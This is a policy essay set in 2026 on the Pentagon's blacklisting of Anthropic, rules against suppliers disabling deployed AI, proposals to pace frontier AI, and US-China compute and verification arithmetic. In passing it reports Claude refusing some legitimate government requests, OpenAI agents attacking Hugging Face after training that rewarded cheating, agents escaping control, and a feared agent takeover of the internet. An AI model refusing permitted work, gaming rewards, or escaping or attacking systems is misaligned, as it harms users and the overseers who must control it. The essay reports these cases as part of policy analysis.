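In January 2026, after the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Anthropic's AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but it alarmed Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. In a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026), he said he imagined that "some refusal happened for the next fight" and left American forces in danger. Models do sometimes refuse requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude turned down some from the Centers for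 Disease Control, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop the use it had asked about, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the country needs. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very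 close here."

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the older law. She found that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model that the Pentagon is running, or see what users ask it. The two restrictions were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it.

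On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who could manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic might be unable to switch off today's Claude, but the Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes.

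That designation is still in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. The case was still open in mid-November.

The government's best argument, made by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), is that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason to choose another supplier, and nobody in the case disputes that the Pentagon may do so. It is a much weaker reason to brand the company a security risk. Anthropic had put its limits in writing, so the Pentagon could foresee them. A supplier that agrees to everything and then balks in the middle of a war would be far more dangerous, and the blacklisting gives other companies a reason to keep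 their doubts to themselves.

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon some effort. Palantir had built parts of its Maven targeting system around it (Reuters, *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). The Pentagon planned to finish by the end of August but did not stop using Claude until around the start of October, according to a BBC report cited by 정 in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). Michael said in September that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better". He had a strong incentive to say so, but nobody has shown publicly that the change hurt the forces much.

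The dispute did not deter other suppliers either. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and SpaceX, to run their AI on its classified networks. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers continued to do business with the Pentagon. Any serious harm from losing a supplier's trust has not appeared yet. The government also seems to have limited its own boycott, since the National Security Agency reportedly kept using Mythos Preview.

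### No off switch

In June, NSPM-11 addressed Michael's fear by requiring that no supplier be able to disable or alter a system in use without the government's approval. The White House also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agencies can grant waivers for up to a year.

An agency can meet most of this demand by taking a finished copy of a model, running it on computers that the maker can't reach, and testing each new version before switching to it. According to Lin, the Pentagon's version of Claude already worked much like this.

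The rule is harder to apply when the maker discovers a dangerous fault. A company that learns its model gives wrong coordinates in some situations would normally withdraw or change it immediately, but under NSPM-11 it has to get approval first. Requiring approval is sensible if an official can answer within minutes, because a sudden shutdown could also kill people. If approval takes a week, troops may rely for that week on a model that its maker considers unsafe.

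No contract clause can secure the next version of a model either, because the company may decline to build it or may train it to refuse certain tasks. The government can protect itself by having several suppliers. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael now says relying on a single model was a mistake.

It is also unclear whether a supplier may still set limits in its contract. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the termination rule as aimed at companies that want to limit government use of their products. But the memorandum's text concerns the ability to prevent use and does not explicitly require suppliers to accept every lawful use. Nguyen and Horowitz note that it leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority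 to set such limits. Nguyen would give that authority to Congress, which makes sense because a statute is harder for a secretary of war to change quickly.

Trump signed NSPM-11 a week before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The US government was demanding protection from its suppliers, and foreign customers who lost access to Fable and Mythos would presumably have wanted the same protection from the US government.

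### When do soldiers and citizens rely on AI?

A weapon adds nothing to a state's power if soldiers distrust it and switch it off, so operators need some confidence in it. They also need to know when to doubt it, because automation bias leads people to accept bad advice from machines.

In experiments published in 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from a computer that sometimes made mistakes. The students trusted it at first, but after seeing its mistakes they distrusted even a reliable version. Those who had been told why it might err kept more of their trust and relied on it more, including when they shouldn't have. An explanation can therefore increase reliance without making it more appropriate, which is a problem for the view that operator trust is good in itself.

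The US Air Force has had more success with a system that pilots can predict. Since 2014 it has fitted F-16s with software that takes over if the plane is about to hit the ground, and this has saved at least ten pilots. The designers put avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing crashes, so the software waits until the last moment. Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed pilots and found that reports of saves built trust and that needless takeovers threatened it. However, this is conventional software with one narrow job, and a language model that summarizes intelligence has no comparably simple rule to learn.

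Paul Lushenko, an American army officer, surveyed officers at two US war colleges about AI-enabled weapons. Their trust depended on how the systems worked, how much a human oversaw them, how effective they seemed, and what rules governed their use. Many would support buying such weapons but did not want to fight alongside them. The survey measured attitudes, and officers might act differently in combat.

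Workplace rules and software limits can affect AI use more than trust does. One official told Vincent that staff had to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in, which should increase use whether or not they trust it. Another said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, because GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service, could not build agents or work inside an inbox.

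Americans are wary of AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In all five surveys that Our World in Data compared in November, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. Ipsos's 32-country survey for 2026 found people in Asia more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America. That excitement might help China spread AI through its economy.

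People use technology they don't trust. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66 percent of people said they regularly used AI, though only 46 percent were willing to trust it. Public distrust is more likely to slow a country down through politics than by reducing use, for example if voters block data centers or demand strict rules after an accident. Australia's plan for an AI regulator after the Medicare breach is an early example of the latter.

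### Can unpredictability deter?

Some strategists think a state gains by being unpredictable to its enemies. The best version of this argument is Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose an island is worth 8 to the country that holds it and 4 to a rival, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The rival won't believe a threat to start a war over the island, because the defender would lose 100 to save 8. But the defender could send warships that create a 5 percent chance of an uncontrolled nuclear war. Its expected loss would be 5, which is less than the island is worth to it, so the rival can believe it would send them. The rival's expected loss would also be 5, which is more than the 4 it hopes to gain, so it stays away.

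This works only if the rival knows what causes the danger and can end it by backing off. An autonomous warship that sometimes fires for no reason also creates a risk of war, but the rival can't reduce that risk by leaving the island alone, and may even decide to sink the ship first. Schelling's argument therefore supports leaving an enemy unsure how far a crisis might go, but not fielding AI that one's own commanders can't predict.

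Leaders who try to seem unpredictable have a poor record. A rival has little reason to behave well if it expects trouble either way. In October 1969, Richard Nixon secretly put nuclear forces on alert, hoping Soviet leaders would fear that he might do anything to end the Vietnam War and would press North Vietnam to settle, but they did not. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), the political scientist Roseanne McManus compared leaders by their reputation for madness and found that such a reputation generally weakened deterrence, though it could help in some crises.

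### What trust cannot do

A trusted state that can't defend itself may still be attacked. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in several major crises judged an opponent's threats by its power and interests, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word. If he is right, a good reputation adds less to a deterrent threat than critics of the doctrine suppose.

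Most of those critics would still keep the weapons, because they want assurance to accompany a deterrent threat, not replace it. Ukraine's experience is an argument against relying on a rival's promises without any means of defense, but it is weaker evidence about whether a heavily armed United States gains by making its own promises more believable.

Openness can also help an enemy. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the inspections needed to check an agreement may show the other side what to attack. By several accounts, American intelligence agencies used United Nations inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government, and the information helped them choose targets for air strikes in 1998. A company that reports how its AI agents escaped control may likewise teach attackers how to get in. It also loses customers, while its rivals learn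 from the report without losing any.

Engineers might reduce the danger by letting a rival check a single claim without seeing anything else. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a security processor to AI chips that could confirm, for instance, that a data center had followed agreed rules for training. Each side could design its own processor, and the chip would lock unless the two processors agreed. Inspectors would also take apart one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 tampered devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, rising to over 99 percent with 5,000. But Aarne and Petrie expect most existing commercial designs are not secure enough for this, so a government could not rely on the idea today.

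The most difficult objection is that nobody can observe the main benefit of trust, which is the attack or race that never happened. The claims about alliances and about how operators treat faulty machines have real evidence behind them, though the experiments on operators are small. The evidence that unreliability drives away customers and suppliers is thin, and what happened after the Anthropic dispute counts somewhat against that claim. The largest claim, that a predictable America would make China less likely to race or attack, rests almost entirely on argument and Cold War analogies. Supporters of speed have the same problem, since they cannot count the attacks that an American lead in AI has prevented.

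## Can the leader slow down without losing?

In 2026 the heads of most leading American AI companies called for slowing frontier development while people keep deploying existing AI. The leading state can slow down somewhat on its own, but beyond a certain point it falls behind unless its rival slows down too. How far it can slow without losing its lead therefore depends largely on where that point lies and what the rival would accept.

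### What the proposals would slow

In July, more than 1,000 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they asked the US government to support work with other countries on technology and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

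In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown because AI had started to speed up the work of building its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have been pointless because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

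Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, since competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and has begun to. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei within a day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had already opposed slowing down.

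On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include risk assessments, audits, resident evaluators and a "speed limit". The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

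How far such a wait sets a company back depends on how much the new model would have sped up research, because researchers can keep using the old one. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a 75-day wait sets the company back 25 days, and a 14-day wait sets it back less than five. If it would make research ten times as fast, the 75-day wait sets the company back more than 67 days. The rule therefore causes little delay when progress is ordinary but a lot when AI is improving itself quickly, which is when Amodei is most worried.

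OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each limit only by showing that they had adequate safeguards. The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric average is 1/4, so its perplexity is 4.

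Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because OpenAI partly blamed the Hugging Face attack on training that had rewarded cheating.

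In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose instead to cap the share of computing power that companies use for research into more capable models. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company cuts that research from 64 percent of its computing power to 19 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They doubt that this would be enough on its own, and would use the year to negotiate something more durable. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, prefers a conditional version, in which companies would shift resources out of automated AI research only if that research crossed a threshold of severe risk.

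Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His government will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

| Proposal | What it would slow | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet | All development and use |
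| Amodei, September | Development that outruns safety work | Model training at a slower rate, and use of finished models |
| Amodei, November | Use of each new model in AI research, plus training that the government judges too risky | Research with older models, and sales |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Models beyond an agreed limit, until their makers show safeguards | Everything below the limit |
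| Larsen and Dean, November | Research into more capable models | Customer service and safety research |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Nothing directly | All development and use, with more disclosure |

None of these would stop a hospital or an army from adopting a model that is already on sale. Hegseth could keep his 30-day deadline under any of them, though he would have fewer new models to deploy.

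### How much can the United States slow down alone?

Parrack accepts that pacing makes AI safer and asks whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead. His first argument is that sprinting also wastes time. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has had to notify more than 100 organizations about the behavior of its agents. If a sprinting company lost two months a year to accidents, a careful company that avoided them all could work at five-sixths of the speed and make the same progress over the year. This is a fair case for mild pacing, but avoiding accidents wouldn't make up for the time lost by working at half speed.

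The case for slowing down further depends on the American advantage in chips. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power, and that a leading American lab has 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American lab could therefore match the Chinese lab's pace with 29 percent of its own computing power. If it used 57 percent, twice what the Chinese lab uses, its research would still be about 1.4 times as fast, and the other 43 percent could go to safety, security and customers.

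Larsen and Dean's example comes very close to this break-even point. Cutting research from 64 to 19 percent of the American lab's computing leaves it with 30 percent of its former research computing, just enough to keep up with a Chinese lab that spends 64 percent of its own, smaller supply on research. Under Larsen and Dean's 15 percent cap, the American lab would have 18 percent less research computing than the Chinese one and would advance about a tenth more slowly.

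Parrack also applies this calculation to whole countries. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If China uses half a unit for research, the United States can do the same and have 8.5 units left, 17 times what China has left. Those chips could run AI workers in the economy and the armed forces, with several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. But American labs compete with one another, so each might need to match China's research. If four labs did, the United States would have 14 times what China has left.

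Other estimates of the chip lead are lower, but not low enough to change the conclusion. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 percent of computing capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of about six to one. Dan Wang puts the ratio at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Even at RAND's ratio, the United States would have about 12 times as much computing power left as China after matching China's research once.

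However, matching the pace of Chinese research would not preserve the American lead in models. So far, copying has probably made up for slower Chinese research and kept the gap at about seven months. If American labs slowed to the speed of Chinese research and Chinese labs kept copying at the old rate, the Chinese labs would close a seven-month gap in about 15 months. After that they would have nothing left to copy, and the two sides would advance together.

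Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, China would slow down too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less to steal. That is right in the long run, but Chinese companies could catch up before they run out of things to copy. Parrack would use the slowdown to secure American labs against spies, which would make the lead last longer. Even so, his plan would mostly use up the lead in models and rely on the lead in chips.

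### Three ways the plan could fail

Parrack considers three objections, and each can be checked against his own figures.

China might pool its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough computing power for one lab to match the Americans. It estimates that China has enough chips to match a leading American training run, which uses about 100,000, and could perhaps keep pace with runs of up to 300,000 or 500,000. If current trends continue, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030.

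If the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, an American lab with more than a ninth of the US total has more than all of China. A lab with a fifth could match a Chinese project that used every chip in China, but this would take 56 percent of the lab's computing power instead of 29. It would have much less room to slow down, and a lab with a ninth or less would have none. Putting every chip into one project would also leave China with none for its companies or its army.

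Export controls might fail, which is a greater danger because Parrack's whole argument depends on chips.

| American lab's computing power, compared with its Chinese counterpart's | Share it needs to match Chinese research | Speed of its research if it uses everything |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times (Parrack's estimate) | 29% | 1.9 times as fast |
| 1.75 times (half the advantage) | 57% | 1.3 times as fast |
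| 1.17 times (a third of the advantage) | 86% | 1.1 times as fast |

In the last row, the United States can hardly slow down at all. But it would also gain little by speeding up, since its research would be only slightly faster than China's. Weak controls are therefore a better reason to fix the controls than to build models faster. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes American policy as divided between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls strictly, and expects something in between. That outlook is too uncertain for a pacing plan that depends on a large chip lead.

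The United States might also lose its lead by accident, perhaps because a Chinese company has a better model than anyone realizes. Suppose China gets three months ahead before Washington notices. An American lab that went back to full speed would catch up in a little over three months if its research were 1.9 times as fast as China's. Pacing by reallocation helps because the lab still has its chips and can move them back to research.

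The figure of 1.9 is based on the assumption that American and Chinese models are equally good. If China's better AI had doubled the speed of Chinese research, the American lab would keep falling behind even at full speed. Parrack's plan is safest while AI speeds up research only moderately. If a sudden jump is possible, the United States needs a larger margin and very good intelligence about Chinese labs. It also has more reason to slow down, because its own companies are most likely to lose control during such a jump.

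### Objections in Washington

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) has a similar suspicion, though he starts from a very different position and agrees that an unregulated race for customers and investors is dangerous. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

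They have a point about some of the designs. If every company may spend up to 15 percent of its computing power on research, the company with the most chips keeps the largest research budget, and smaller rivals find it harder to catch up. But a rule can benefit Anthropic and still make the country safer. Sacks's objection is a good reason for Congress, rather than the companies, to write the rules and choose the evaluators, though it doesn't show whether the rules are needed.

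Other opponents are more concerned about China. House Speaker Mike Johnson fears that the United States would lose its edge, and Leavy (2026) makes the same complaint in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Wang, who puts the American lead at six to nine months, thinks Americans need to settle their fears about AI to pull ahead. By December 1, Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

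Supporters of regulation used to have an easier answer. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that safety rules would cost American companies perhaps 1 or 2 percent, which is tiny compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power. A cap that removes three-quarters of a company's research computing is a much bigger sacrifice. Johnson's worry is reasonable if American companies slow down past the break-even point while China does not slow down, but it is a much weaker objection to a 14-day wait.

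### What would China accept?

The blogger josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work. Parrack's figures suggest that a moderate one could work, but going much further would require China to slow down too.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to encourage a mutual deal by being ready to threaten "throttling", which means holding China back if it refuses.

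Suppose racing is worth 3 to China, a deal between equals is worth 2.5, and a deal that keeps it in second place is worth 1. China would reject both deals. An American threat that lowered the value of racing by 1 would make the equal deal better than racing, but the threat would have to be more than twice as large to make China accept second place. If the United States offers better terms, it can make a smaller threat, which is easier to believe because carrying it out would hurt the United States less.

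The United States could restrict trade to hold China back, but recent experience shows that trade threats can have limited effect. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare-earth minerals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, and within weeks both governments had suspended their measures. China can hurt American industry too, so it may doubt that Washington would keep up the pressure for years. For a threat to work, Chinese leaders would also need to believe that the pressure would end if they complied.

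Some Chinese experts see the American proposals as containment, and Amodei's writing gives them grounds for suspicion. In June he published a policy essay that, according to Fudan University's summary, describes an American-led coalition that would tighten chip controls and "help secure democratic leadership" in AI. Anthropic has also said that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it first defends its advantage in computing power. A strong position helps in a negotiation, but if the Americans insist on keeping nine times as many chips as China, they are offering it the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib say it will refuse.

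If Parrack is right that the United States can slow down and stay stronger than China, a joint slowdown becomes harder to negotiate, because China has less reason to think it would be fair. The United States may eventually have to choose between slowing down alone, which would keep its full advantage in chips, and a deeper joint slowdown, which would give up some of that advantage.

So far, the two governments have discussed smaller matters. AI was at the top of the agenda for the leaders' autumn meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Trump hosted Xi for a state visit in September, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his second essay. The hotline could help each side explain an accident, and in June they had no stable channel for doing so. It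 doesn't limit what either side builds, and neither Trump nor Xi has announced any such limit.

### What could inspectors check?

Compliance is easiest to check inside a company that cooperates. Resident evaluators can read its records, watch training and talk to staff, and an auditor can compare its reported use of chips with its logs. Anthropic's evaluators can see whether the company keeps to its 14-day wait. No Chinese official has the same access, so Beijing would have to trust evaluators an American company had let in.

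Satellites can find large data centers and help analysts estimate how much electricity they use. A trusted server can also help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Nvidia has built optional software that can check a chip's location. Such checks could expose smuggling, but they don't show what work a chip is doing.

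Checking the training itself is harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would later examine some of the chips, and the owner would have to show that each snapshot came from a declared training run. If 1 percent of a country's chips worked on a secret run, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 percent did, the chance would be 26 percent. Inspectors would also need to track chip sales from the factory onward, because the method misses chips they don't know about. No country has a system like this yet, and the security processors that Aarne and Petrie propose are not ready either.

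Reinforcement learning may also be hard for inspectors to detect. A model in this kind of training spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers, so power use and network traffic may not show whether it is being trained or used. Inspectors also can't measure new ideas, and satellite images won't show that a researcher has found a way to train the same model with half the computing power.

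The United States could tolerate fairly weak checks on China. If both sides agreed to do research at the same speed, and a Chinese lab secretly used 20 percent more computing power than it declared, its research would be about 10 percent faster by Parrack's rule. The lab would need nearly six years to erase a seven-month lead, unless its AI started speeding up research much more than before.

China would need much stricter checks on the United States. If American companies hid a tenth of the country's chips, they would be hiding almost as much computing power as China has in total.
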